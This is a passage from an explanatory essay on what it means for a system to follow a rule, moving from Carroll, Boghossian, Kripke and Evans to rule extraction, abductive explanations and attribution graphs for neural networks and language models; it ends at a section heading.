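The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to force it logically to accept Z. Achilles replies that it must also grant C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has him write it down, but still does not accept Z. Achilles therefore adds D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then needs E. When the narrator of *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several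 million more.

Every statement in the notebook is true, and the Tortoise accepts them all, but it never concludes Z. Accepting that Z follows from A and B is different from concluding Z, so Achilles could fill any number of notebooks without getting the Tortoise to draw the conclusion. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard the piece as a classic.

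MYCIN avoided the Tortoise's predicament because it had an interpreter. Rule 037 was a stored structure that did nothing until the interpreter checked its conditions and recorded the conclusion. Suppose the programmers had added a rule that whenever Rule 037 and its conditions hold, its conclusion holds too. The interpreter would have had to apply that rule as well, and the program would have been no closer to a diagnosis. At some point a system has to move from premises to conclusion without looking up another statement that permits the step. A trace that lists only rules therefore leaves out whatever applies them, however many rules it lists.

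### Must a reasoner see that the conclusion follows?

If people also just move from one thought to the next, it is hard to say what makes some of these movements reasoning. Boghossian describes a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. Yet the man has not inferred that people suffer from his own enjoyment. Boghossian thinks this is because he doesn't regard his fun as any support for the conclusion. He therefore proposes the Taking Condition, under which a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

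The condition explains some puzzling facts. A mathematician who learns that her argument is not deductively valid will be upset, while a scientist may not mind as long as his evidence makes the conclusion likely. They seem to be making different kinds of inference, and Boghossian attributes the difference to how each takes the premises to support the conclusion. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, yet it seems impossible for an ordinary person to infer it from them in one step. On Boghossian's account, an ordinary person cannot do so because they cannot see that the axioms support the theorem until they know the proof.

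It is hard to say what "taking" is. Someone who knows that it rained last night, and that if it rained the streets are wet, concludes that the streets are wet. If she also needs, as a further premise, the belief that these two facts imply the conclusion, she faces the same regress as Achilles. If the belief is only in the background, Boghossian has to explain how a background belief differs from a premise. Presumably she bases her conclusion on the premise and not on the background belief, but basing a conclusion on something is what he set out to explain. The belief that premises support a conclusion also seems too sophisticated for a child who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and works out that the friend must be hiding somewhere else.

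Boghossian then considers whether taking could consist in following a rule, such as modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". But the woman who follows the email rule apparently has to notice that a message has arrived and infer that the rule requires her to answer it. If every inference involves following a rule and following a rule always involves an inference, nobody can ever begin to infer anything. In 2012 Boghossian concluded that we should probably accept rule-following as something we cannot analyse further.

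Boghossian later became more hopeful. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he argues that a reasoner can take premises to support a conclusion through a direct intellectual impression, without inferring that they do. This state, which is usually tacit in quick everyday reasoning, can then control her thinking without a further inference, much as a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left controls his stroke. Boghossian denies that machines infer in his sense, because we do not hold them responsible for reasoning well or badly. His denial concerns which processes to call inference, so it leaves open whether a rule can guide a machine.

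The tennis player example helps Boghossian with the regress, but it also makes the Taking Condition look less necessary. If a state can guide behaviour without an inference about what it requires, perhaps premises can lead to a conclusion just as directly. Wright (2012), in a comment on Boghossian's first paper, recommends dropping the condition. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, make the case in detail. They distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion from *treating* them as support, which means handling them in a way that would be appropriate only if they did support it. Suppose someone thinks that her keys are in her bag or her jacket, and that they are not in her jacket, and concludes that they are in her bag. She treats the first two thoughts as support for the third, but she need not have any thought about support to do so.

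McHugh and Way also argue that the condition explains less than it seems to. If nobody can infer Fermat's theorem directly from the axioms because nobody can directly see that the axioms support it, we still need to know why nobody can see this. The explanation, perhaps a limit on how irrational people can be, may also explain why the inference is impossible, without any mention of taking. As for the depressive, Boghossian grants that taking must cause the conclusion "in the right way". McHugh and Way reply that an account of the right way for premises to cause a conclusion will probably exclude the depressive by itself. They do not give such an account in this paper, so their argument removes one account of inference without supplying another. *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* takes a middle position, on which the inference itself constitutes the representation of support. Nothing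 then has to come before the inference, so the regress does not begin.

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make the more mechanical proposal that rules built into the architecture of the mind guide our basic inferences. They cite an experiment in which people saw a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for two and a half seconds, and then saw "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made "q" easier for them to process. Briefly showing "q" instead did not make "p" easier to process, although the first sentence had brought both to mind. The subjects' minds apparently distinguished a valid inference from an invalid one without consciously judging whether the premises supported the conclusion.

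Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would distinguish the depressive from a reasoner by what could change his habit. A person who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. An association doesn't respond to evidence this way, and weakens only if the two thoughts repeatedly occur apart. Their proposal also fits what Carroll's dialogue suggests, since a built-in rule can work without anyone stating it, as in MYCIN's interpreter. But if the rule isn't written down anywhere, someone has to identify which rule the system is following.

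### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that this is wrong by her own past standards, because by "plus" she always meant *quus*:

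*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If she had meant quus, she should now answer 5. Every sum she has done fits both rules, so her record cannot refute the sceptic. If she says that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, the sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting for small heaps and gives 5 for larger ones. Each rule she cites to interpret the last one is open to another reading, so she too needs an endless series of rules. Nobody seriously believes that she meant quus, but Kripke's challenge is to find the fact about her that makes it false. Boghossian notes that the same challenge applies to inference, since a person who seems to reason by modus ponens might be following a "bent rule" that departs from it in cases too complicated for her to consider.

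One reply is that the fact is a disposition. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never touches water, and the woman was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. One advantage of this reply is that dispositions cover questions nobody has asked, so they distinguish plus from quus at 68 + 57, and from any other rule that differs from plus on sums within her reach. Another is that dispositions require no inner statement of the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts. McHugh and Way favour a dispositional account of rule-following for a similar reason.

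But dispositions are finite too. Addition covers numbers so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, and a rule that departs from addition only for those numbers matches all her dispositions. The account also has trouble with mistakes. Some people tend to forget to carry when they add long columns. If their dispositions settle which rule they follow, they are correctly following a strange rule that omits carrying there, and have made no mistake. A defender can restrict the account to what people would say under ideal conditions, but it is hard to specify conditions free of error without first deciding which answers are errors. Boghossian adds that a rule should *explain* the disposition. We want to say that the woman is disposed to answer 125 because she is adding, but if adding just is having that disposition, it can't explain why she has it.

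Kripke observes that the rule-following problem applies to machines too. A calculating machine's gears may slip, and we can call the result a malfunction only by appealing to the program its designer intended. A learned model has no such program, and its training examples are finite, so they fit many rules. The standard for calling its answers mistakes has to come from elsewhere, such as medicine or arithmetic. But an investigator can examine the model to find out which internal mechanism produces its answers.

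### Two speakers of a small language

The philosopher Gareth Evans used an invented language to show how such an investigation might go. Wright (1986) describes and criticises the example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", *Fa* means that John is bald.

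We can describe what a speaker of this language knows in two ways. The first is a list of 100 statements, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The second has only 21 statements. Ten give the person each name refers to, ten give what each predicate applies to, and the last is that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the person named. Both assign the same meaning to every sentence. Suppose one speaker has memorised the 100 meanings separately and another has learned the words and how to combine them. An examiner could test both on all 100 sentences, whereas no one could test a person on every addition. Both speakers would get full marks, so the examiner could not tell which was which even from a complete record of their behaviour.

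Evans distinguishes the two speakers by what causes their answers. When he ascribes a disposition to a speaker, he means that some underlying state produces the behaviour. The first speaker has 100 such states, one for each sentence. The second has 20, one for each word. Two of these states help explain her understanding of any given sentence, and each state helps explain her understanding of ten. This answers Boghossian's complaint that dispositions cannot explain themselves, because the underlying state can explain why a speaker has the disposition.

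The difference shows when a speaker suffers an injury or learns a new name. If an injury destroys the first speaker's state for *Fa*, he can still understand the other 99 sentences. If the second speaker loses her state for *a*, she loses all ten sentences about John. If she loses her state for *F* as well, she loses 19 sentences in total, since *Fa* belongs to both groups. Now suppose the language gains an eleventh name, for Mary, and someone explains to both speakers the sentence that says Mary is bald. The second speaker can immediately use the new name with the other nine predicates, while the first still has to memorise those nine sentences.

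Evans thought a satisfactory account of the speaker's nervous system would be decisive. Wright thinks this gets the order of evidence wrong, because we would choose between accounts of the nervous system by how well they fitted the patterns of learning and loss. Either way, the evidence includes what happens when the speaker's abilities are disturbed or extended, as well as whether her present answers are correct.

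Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general test, which Budding quotes. When several of a system's transitions from input to output show a common pattern, the test is whether the system contains a mechanism that acts as "a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". A rule guides a system if a single internal state or mechanism causes all the outputs the rule covers. The rule that sentences containing *a* are about John guides the second speaker, while the first speaker's answers only fit it.

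Evans and Davies call the second speaker's states tacit knowledge, but Evans denied that they amount to beliefs. A person who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, warn her family, or eat tiny amounts to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. A rat that once fell ill from the food simply avoids it. The speaker's state for *a* resembles the rat's because its only role is to help her understand sentences about John. She need not accept any statement about the name, so Carroll's regress does not arise.

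Wright objects that the second description has 21 statements, but Evans finds only 20 states. No state corresponds to the statement about how names and predicates combine, although the description would be useless without it. Wright takes this to show that Evans has misinterpreted the statements. Carroll's dialogue suggests a milder conclusion. If the way of combining words were one more stored item, something would still have to combine it with the others. The combining more plausibly lies in how the 20 states work together, just as the interpreter, not an additional rule, carried out MYCIN's inferences.

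Wright also asks why anyone should credit the speaker with the 21 statements. One could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single state is involved in every sentence containing *a*. This is a good objection to treating the criterion as a theory of what speakers know about meaning. It is a weaker objection to using the criterion as a test of guidance, because the added causal claim is what the test is meant to establish.

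The criterion is weaker than Boghossian's in an important way, because someone can meet it without reasoning. If a single lasting state linked all the depressive's thoughts of fun to thoughts of suffering, that state would be the common cause of the whole pattern, and he would count as guided by a rule. The criterion identifies what drives a pattern of behaviour, but not whether the pattern is good or amounts to acting for a reason.

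### What a trace would have to show

MYCIN's rules easily meet this standard. If a programmer had deleted Rule 037, every conclusion the program drew using it would have lost its support, and inferences that did not depend on the rule would have stayed the same.

Anyone who includes a rule in a trace of a learned model's decision makes a claim about all the cases the rule covers. A record of how the network handled one patient cannot show that the same mechanism handles the others, just as one correct answer about John cannot show which kind of speaker gave it. An investigator would have to identify a state inside the network, show that it operates in all the cases the rule covers, and then alter it. If the rule guides the network, the outputs in those cases should change together while unrelated outputs stay the same.

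Davies himself doubted that neural networks could pass. He thought a common mechanism needed all the inputs it handled to share an identical property, and networks represent the same thing differently in different contexts. The pattern of activity for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models represent words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers, which may be enough to send them through the same mechanism, and she finds preliminary support in experiments that intervene on a network's internal states. She accepts that the match is imperfect. One part of a network may serve several unrelated purposes, and several parts may do the same job, so disabling one of them changes little even though it was contributing.

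These complications make the test harder to apply to the hospital's network for identifying bacteria, but they don't change its purpose. Suppose the network gives the same answer as Rule 037 for every patient anyone tries. It may contain a mechanism that responds to the rule's four conditions and produces the answer in all these cases. Or it may have memorised thousands of patients and match each new one to the most similar. An accurate trace would then list the old patients it had matched, and a printout of Rule 037 would be a false account of how the network reached its answer, even if every diagnosis was correct.

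## Can a trained network be restated as rules?

A hospital that wants readable rules like MYCIN's, but learned from its own records, can either replace the network with a model trained to consist of rules or keep the network and ask researchers to work out rules that describe it. The two sets of rules might look identical, but the computer would run only the first set.

One artificial neuron is enough to show the difference. Suppose a bank decides on small loans with a single unit that has three inputs: whether the applicant has a sufficient income, has never defaulted on a loan, and has a steady job. Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training has set the weights, and the unit approves a loan when

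3 × income + 2 × no default + 2 × steady job ≥ 4

Only eight kinds of applicant are possible, so the unit's whole behaviour fits in a table.

| Income | No default | Steady job | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | refuse |
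| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

The unit approves everyone who has at least two of the three and refuses everyone else.

### Models that are rules already

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the computer tries in order until one applies. A training program can choose the questions or statements by fitting them to past cases, so nobody has to interview a specialist. For the bank, it might produce a tree whose first question is about income. An applicant with an income then needs either a clean record or a steady job, and an applicant without an income needs both. An applicant's path through the tree is a trace in the same sense as MYCIN's, because the computer followed that path to reach the decision.

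In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that is a trade secret and can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. A list of three learned rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

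Rudin also argued against explaining opaque models at all. If a simple explanation agreed with the model in every case, it could replace the model, so a separate explanation must disagree with the model in some cases. Even when its predictions match the model's, it may name the wrong factor. Criminal history is correlated with race in American data, so a rule based on race could reproduce many predictions of a model that uses criminal history but not race.

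The argument is strong against simple descriptions of a whole model but weaker against an explanation of a single decision, which can be exactly right about that decision without being able to replace the model. Rudin's claim that rules need not reduce accuracy is most plausible where each input means something by itself, like an age or a number of offences. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so nobody would expect three rules about pixels to recognise a face.

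As with MYCIN, the printed rules are guaranteed to be the ones the program used, but no specialist has vouched for learned rules. The rule about young men is on the list because it fitted past records. A 19-year-old defendant can read exactly why the program predicted his arrest and still object that his age and sex are no grounds for keeping him in jail.

### Reading rules off the weights

Researchers were already extracting rules from trained networks in the late 1980s. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed the methods in 1995 and sorted them largely by whether each method used the network's internals.

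The methods that did look inside the network examined one unit at a time, searching for combinations of inputs that bring the unit to its threshold whatever its other inputs are. In the bank's unit, no single input reaches the threshold of 4, but any two do. Income with either a clean record or a steady job totals 5, and a clean record with a steady job totals 4. The search therefore yields three rules, each with two conditions, which together reproduce the whole table.

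The number of such rules can grow quickly with the number of inputs. If a unit has 30 equally weighted inputs and needs any 15 of them, about 155 million different combinations would each need a rule. In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik avoided this by grouping similar weights, replacing each weight with its group's average, and writing rules of the form "at least *M* of these *N* conditions". The average weight in the bank's unit is 7/3, or about 2.33. One input gives 2.33, which is too little, and two give 4.67, which is enough, so the method returns "at least two of the three". The unit with 30 inputs also needs only one rule, "at least 15 of the 30".

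The averaged unit gives the same result as the original for all eight of the first applicants, but it can give a different result for others. Suppose the bank starts grading income from 0 to 1, and an applicant with a clean record but no steady job scores 0.7 for income. The original unit gives her 3 × 0.7 + 2 = 4.1, so she gets the loan. The averaged unit gives her 2.33 × 1.7, or about 3.97, so she is refused.

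Even where the extracted rules are exactly right, the unit reached its decisions by adding up its weighted inputs and comparing the total with 4, not by applying the rules. If an engineer reduced the weight on income from 3 to 1, both rules that mention income would fail, because each total would drop to 3, while the third rule would still hold. Someone reading three separate rules would have no reason to expect one change to break two of them. The rules fit the unit's decisions, but none has its own mechanism guiding those decisions.

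Networks with several layers add a problem of vocabulary, because the inputs (such as "steady job") and the outputs have names but the units in between do not. A rule extracted from the middle of a network might be "if units 3 and 8 are on, unit 14 is on", which, unlike a MYCIN rule, has no translation into English.

### Using the network as an oracle

In 1996, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik took the other approach with TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a network's outputs and ignores its weights. The program treats the network as an oracle that it can query with any input.

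TREPAN starts with the training cases, but labels each with the network's output instead of the true answer. It finds the question that best separates the outputs, splits the cases by their answers to it, and repeats this in each branch. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of cases as the branches divide, but TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the conditions along a branch and label them with the network. It extends the tree first where it expects to gain the most agreement with the network, and stops while the tree is small enough for a person to read. Its questions can take the form "at least *M* of *N*", so a single question can represent the bank's unit.

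This works for any model, because the program needs only inputs and outputs. TREPAN would therefore build the same tree for the bank's unit, a stored table of the eight decisions, and a clerk who had memorised them.

The usual measure of success for extracted rules is *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which they give the same output as the model. Suppose somebody summarises the bank's unit with a single rule: approve applicants who have an income and a clean record, and refuse all others. The rule agrees with the unit on the first two rows of the table and the last four. It refuses two applicants whom the unit approves, one with an income, a job and a past default, and the other with a clean record and a job but no income. Its fidelity is therefore six out of eight, or 75%.

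That figure gives every row equal weight, but real applicants would not be spread evenly across the rows. If 90 out of 100 applicants had all three advantages and the other ten had an income, a job and a past default, the same rule would have a fidelity of 90%. It would still misstate the model's decision for every applicant with a past default, and they are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. Fidelity compares the rules with the model, not with who repaid their loans, so it does not measure whether the decisions are good.

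### Inputs that guarantee the output

A different approach gives up on describing the whole model. It takes one decision and looks for a few inputs that guarantee it. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, use the definition of an abductive explanation that Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva applied to neural networks in 2019. Suppose a model *N* gives the output *c* for an input with the values *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ. A set *X* of these inputs is an abductive explanation if it meets two conditions:

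- *N* gives *c* for every possible input that has the value *v*ᵢ for each *i* in *X*, whatever its other values are.
- No smaller set contained in *X* has this property.

In their illustration, a network approves credit for a 30-year-old who is employed, has a good loan history and earns 5,000. If employment and loan history together form an abductive explanation, the network would approve any employed applicant with a good loan history, regardless of age or income.

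A simple deletion algorithm finds such a set. It starts with all the inputs fixed at their actual values and goes through them one at a time. If the other fixed inputs still guarantee the output when this one can take any value, the algorithm drops it. Otherwise the input stays fixed.

For the bank's applicant with all three advantages, we test income first. With income free, the clean record and the job still give at least 4, so we drop income. If the record were free too, only the job would be certain and the total could fall to 2, so we keep the record. If we freed the job instead, only the record would be certain and the total could again fall to 2, so we keep the job. The explanation is "no default and steady job".

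If the algorithm tries removing "no default" first, it ends with "income and steady job". If it tries removing the job first, it ends with "income and no default". All three answers are correct, and none would stay correct if it lost a condition. Which one the applicant receives depends only on the order in which the program goes through the inputs. If the bank's form begins with income, her explanation will leave out income, even though it has the largest weight.

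Here the three answers are equally long, but the deletion algorithm can also return a long explanation when a shorter one exists. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a *minimal* explanation, which stops being an explanation if any input is removed, from a *minimum* one, which has the fewest inputs possible.

Abductive explanations can improve even on the trace of a decision tree. Suppose the tree described earlier refuses an applicant who has an income, a past default and no steady job. Her path through the tree includes all three conditions, so a reader might conclude that her income counted against her. The deletion algorithm removes income because the default and the lack of a steady job guarantee a refusal at any income. It keeps those two conditions because a refusal would not be guaranteed without both. The full path accurately records what the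 computer did, but the two remaining conditions better show what settled the decision.

Abductive explanations are still statements about inputs and outputs. The proof shows that certain values suffice for the decision, but it contains no path of reasoning from those values to the result. A stored table of the bank unit's decisions, or a clerk who had memorised them, would have the same abductive explanations as the unit itself. The proof also doesn't show whether the criterion is a good one. If the bank added an input for surnames in the first half of the alphabet and training gave it a weight of 5, Ms Adams's surname would be a correct abductive explanation of her decision. The proof would be sound, but nobody would accept her surname as a justification.

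### What the guarantees cost

Anyone can check eight applicants by hand, but an image network has hundreds of inputs, each with a continuous range of values, so each step of the deletion algorithm requires a proof. The usual method restates the network as a system of equations and inequalities. A solver then searches for an image that keeps the fixed values but changes the output. If the solver proves that none exists, the algorithm can drop the input it is testing.

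This is hard because most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, and 64 neurons have 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion. Solvers can exclude most of them in bulk, but the time needed can still grow steeply as neurons are added. On a dataset of Australian credit applications with 14 inputs, Queiroz and colleagues needed 32 seconds to explain a set of decisions by a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. With three hidden layers it took 150 seconds, and with four it took 6,156.

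They reduced the last figure to 3,867 seconds by domain slicing, which cuts the range of an input in half and treats each half separately. Within each half, some neurons are always on or always off, so the solver has fewer cases to consider. Suppose a neuron computes −*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, where *x*₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and *x*₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Its sum ranges from −0.3 to 0.8. When *x*₂ is in the upper half of its range, at 0.35 or above, the sum is never negative, so the solver can treat the neuron as ordinary addition. The best saving on any dataset was 40%. On the networks with two hidden layers, slicing only added work.

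Sometimes the program can avoid the solver. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, first calculate a rough range for every neuron, like the range of 4 to 7 for the bank's total when only income is free. If the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the program can drop the input at once. The ranges are often too wide to show this, because they don't account for pairs of neurons that cannot reach their extremes together. The program then passes the ranges to the solver, which uses them to simplify its task. For 180 images of digits and a network with six layers of 12 neurons, the total time fell from 3,505 seconds to 376, but the smallest networks again took longer than before.

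In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) shrink the network by merging neurons that behave alike. They track the error this introduces, so that any set of inputs that guarantees the small network's output also guarantees the original network's output. When the small network is too crude to show whether a set of inputs guarantees the output, they split some of the merged neurons again. The average time per image fell from 208 seconds to 122 for handwritten digits, and from 23,504 seconds to 10,235 (nearly three hours) for German traffic signs.

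The proofs need much more computing than Anchors, a popular method that estimates from samples which inputs suffice. Anchors took about a second or less per image in the same comparison. But when Bassan and colleagues checked its explanations, only 25% of those for digits guaranteed the output, along with 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small colour photographs. An applicant who relied on such an explanation would usually be wrong to think that the inputs it listed guaranteed the decision.

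However, the proofs for images are restricted in their own way, because Bassan and colleagues and FAME both let the remaining inputs vary only slightly around their actual values. A bank doing the same would tell the applicant that her record and her job guarantee the loan as long as her income stays within, say, 1% of its present level. That is a much weaker guarantee than one that holds at any income, and most applicants would want to know which one they were getting.

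FAME, from the aircraft maker Airbus and several research institutes, tries to free many inputs at once. Inputs that can be freed individually can't always be freed together, so Boumazouza and colleagues calculate how far freeing each input could lower the score, and free a group only if the combined drop stays within a limit. The bank's successful applicant has a total of 7 and the threshold is 4, so the limit is 3. Freeing her income could lower the total by 3, and freeing either of the other inputs could lower it by 2, so any one input can be freed but no two can. For a real network, the program uses cautious estimates of these drops and recalculates them as it frees more inputs.

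For a digit-reading network with only 20 hidden neurons, FAME combined with an exact solver took about 14 seconds per image and left an average of 224 of the 784 pixels fixed. VeriX+, the best earlier program, took equally long and left 280 fixed. On one traffic-sign network, FAME without the exact solver took 7 seconds, compared with 185 for VeriX+. On another, its explanations were slightly larger than those of VeriX+. The hardest test was a network for colour photographs with five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and two further layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's main procedure took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, while the complete version freed 241. Neither result comes with a proof that no more pixels could be freed.

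These explanations have perfect fidelity, since each has a proof that covers every input within its stated range. They are less impressive as rules. A physician could argue with each of the four conditions in MYCIN's Rule 037, but she would have no way to argue with a condition that fixes the exact grey level of 224 pixels.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, drop the requirement that an explanation fix inputs at their exact values. They note which neurons are on or off for the input being explained and hold some or all of them in that state, so the solver does not have to consider both states of those neurons. They add the conditions for those states to the explanation to keep it correct for the original network.

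Their small example has three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden neurons. The first computes 2*x*₁ + *x*₃ and the second computes −*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃. For the input (1, 1, 3), the first is on, the second is off, and the network chooses class 1. It chooses class 1 for every input that leaves the neurons in those states, which happens when 2*x*₁ + *x*₃ is positive and *x*₂ is no greater than *x*₁ + *x*₃. One abductive explanation for the same case is "*x*₁ = 1 and *x*₃ = 3". It is easier to read, but it covers only inputs with those two values and doesn't show that the decision depends on how *x*₂ compares with *x*₁ + *x*₃. Losing that comparison is a real drawback in medical data, where one measurement often matters only in relation to another.

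The method could explain networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons each, within limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation and without confining the inputs to a small neighbourhood. An earlier version that encoded the whole network directly always ran out of time by the fourth layer. Fixing the state of every neuron worked best for the traffic signs and the medical data. On the deeper networks for digits and photographs, it was better to leave free the neurons that switch state when a small change to the image changes its predicted class.

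Unlike an ordinary abductive explanation, the resulting formula includes the states of particular neurons, so it records part of how the network computed its answer. This also makes it much longer. These formulas can take up hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a VeriX explanation. Kolárik and colleagues reply that other programs can turn a formula into a picture within seconds, for example by showing how far each pixel of a digit could darken without changing the classification. Such a picture is useful, but a doctor looking at it is not reading the rule itself.

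### Rules for the parts of a language model

These networks are all far smaller than language models, which have millions or billions of parameters. For language models, researchers have returned to the older idea of reading the weights, one component at a time. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) tries this on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small is a transformer, a network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to every token before it.

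The units of a network have no names, as earlier researchers found when extracting rules. Researchers now look instead for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that stand for something recognisable. To find them, they train a second network to rebuild the activity from a few patterns at a time. They then usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what these have in common. Friedman and colleagues wanted to replace this guess with explicit rules.

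One feature in the first layer is active at "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". Two scores calculated from the weights explain this. One measures how strongly the head attends from "then" to an earlier "If", and the other measures how strongly an attended "If" promotes the feature. Both are positive, which gives the rule that the feature is active if the current token is "then" and "If" came earlier. Rules like this are called skip-grams because they skip whatever comes between the two tokens. Another feature, which responds to text about cars, needs a longer list of pairs, such as "vehicle" followed by "cruise".

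The return to rules also brought back the old problem of scale. The researchers described the head's input with 24,576 features, which makes about 600 million possible pairs for each feature to be explained. They ranked only the 10,000 most promising pairs. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. That is a short list by the standards of the field, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the team looked for 2,048 features in each. At 100 rules per feature, describing the attention heads alone would take nearly 30 million rules, compared with about 500 in all of MYCIN.

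The test of the rules was also fairly easy. The rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that did not activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours rules that apply too widely, because random texts are seldom near misses. The choice of test cases can matter a lot. In the bank's example, the rule "income and no default" would score 100% if the only cases were applicants with all three advantages and applicants with none.

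The researchers themselves identified several ways in which skip-grams fail. One feature is active at "com" after "://", so it appears to mark the end of a web address. But if "twitter" occurs in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature weakens. The correct rule therefore has an exception, which nobody could find by reading the texts that activate the feature most, because "twitter" is missing from them. To confirm that such distractors have an effect, the researchers inserted one to four copies of them at the start of other texts. The features became weaker as more copies were added. Distractors are common even in the first layer, although the paper gives three different figures for the share of features that have one: over a fourth, over a third and a majority.

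Other features depend on counts. One tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times, which a rule about the presence of a single earlier word can't capture. The rules also assume that each pair of features acts independently of all the others, but "If" might promote a feature when it is close to "then" and lose its effect when it is far away, because the head also responds to position. In later layers the descriptions become longer and less accurate.

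Even a perfect set of these rules would only list the conditions under which one feature of one head becomes active. It would not cover the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers, or show what the feature contributes to the model's answer. To find that out, researchers have to trace how one feature affects the next, which they do with causal graphs of internal features.

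## Do the steps inside a network form a line of reasoning?

A person can work out the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. These steps form a line of reasoning, a sequence from premises to a conclusion in which each step supports the next. A language model that answers "Austin" may have gone through the same steps, or it may have seen a similar sentence in training and memorised the ending. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to find out which it does.

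### Drawing the graph

A language model's neurons typically respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues would have learned little from a list of which neurons affect which. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), they describe training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers using features in place of neurons. Training penalised the transcoder for any difference between its output and that of the original layers, and for having many features active at once. The second penalty makes each feature easier to interpret. The transcoder for Claude has 30 million features, an average of 235 of which are active at any one token.

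Replacing Claude's feed-forward layers with the transcoder produces a model that imitates Claude imperfectly. The researchers therefore correct this replacement model separately for each prompt. They add error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder's output is missing. They also copy Claude's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones, and hold it fixed. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as Claude, but only on that prompt.

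The fixed attention pattern also makes it simple to work out how one feature affects another:

effect of one feature on another = activity of the first × weight between them

The effects on a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 1 to the same feature. The total input to "say Austin" is (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 1) = 5, and the "Texas" feature contributes two fifths of it.

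An attribution graph shows every such effect as an arrow. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows that matter least to the output. At the usual setting, it keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so its arrows are only hypotheses about Claude. To test them, the researchers alter a group of features in Claude itself and watch how the output changes. Davies's common-cause criterion for following a rule requires this kind of experiment.

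### Dallas, Texas, Austin

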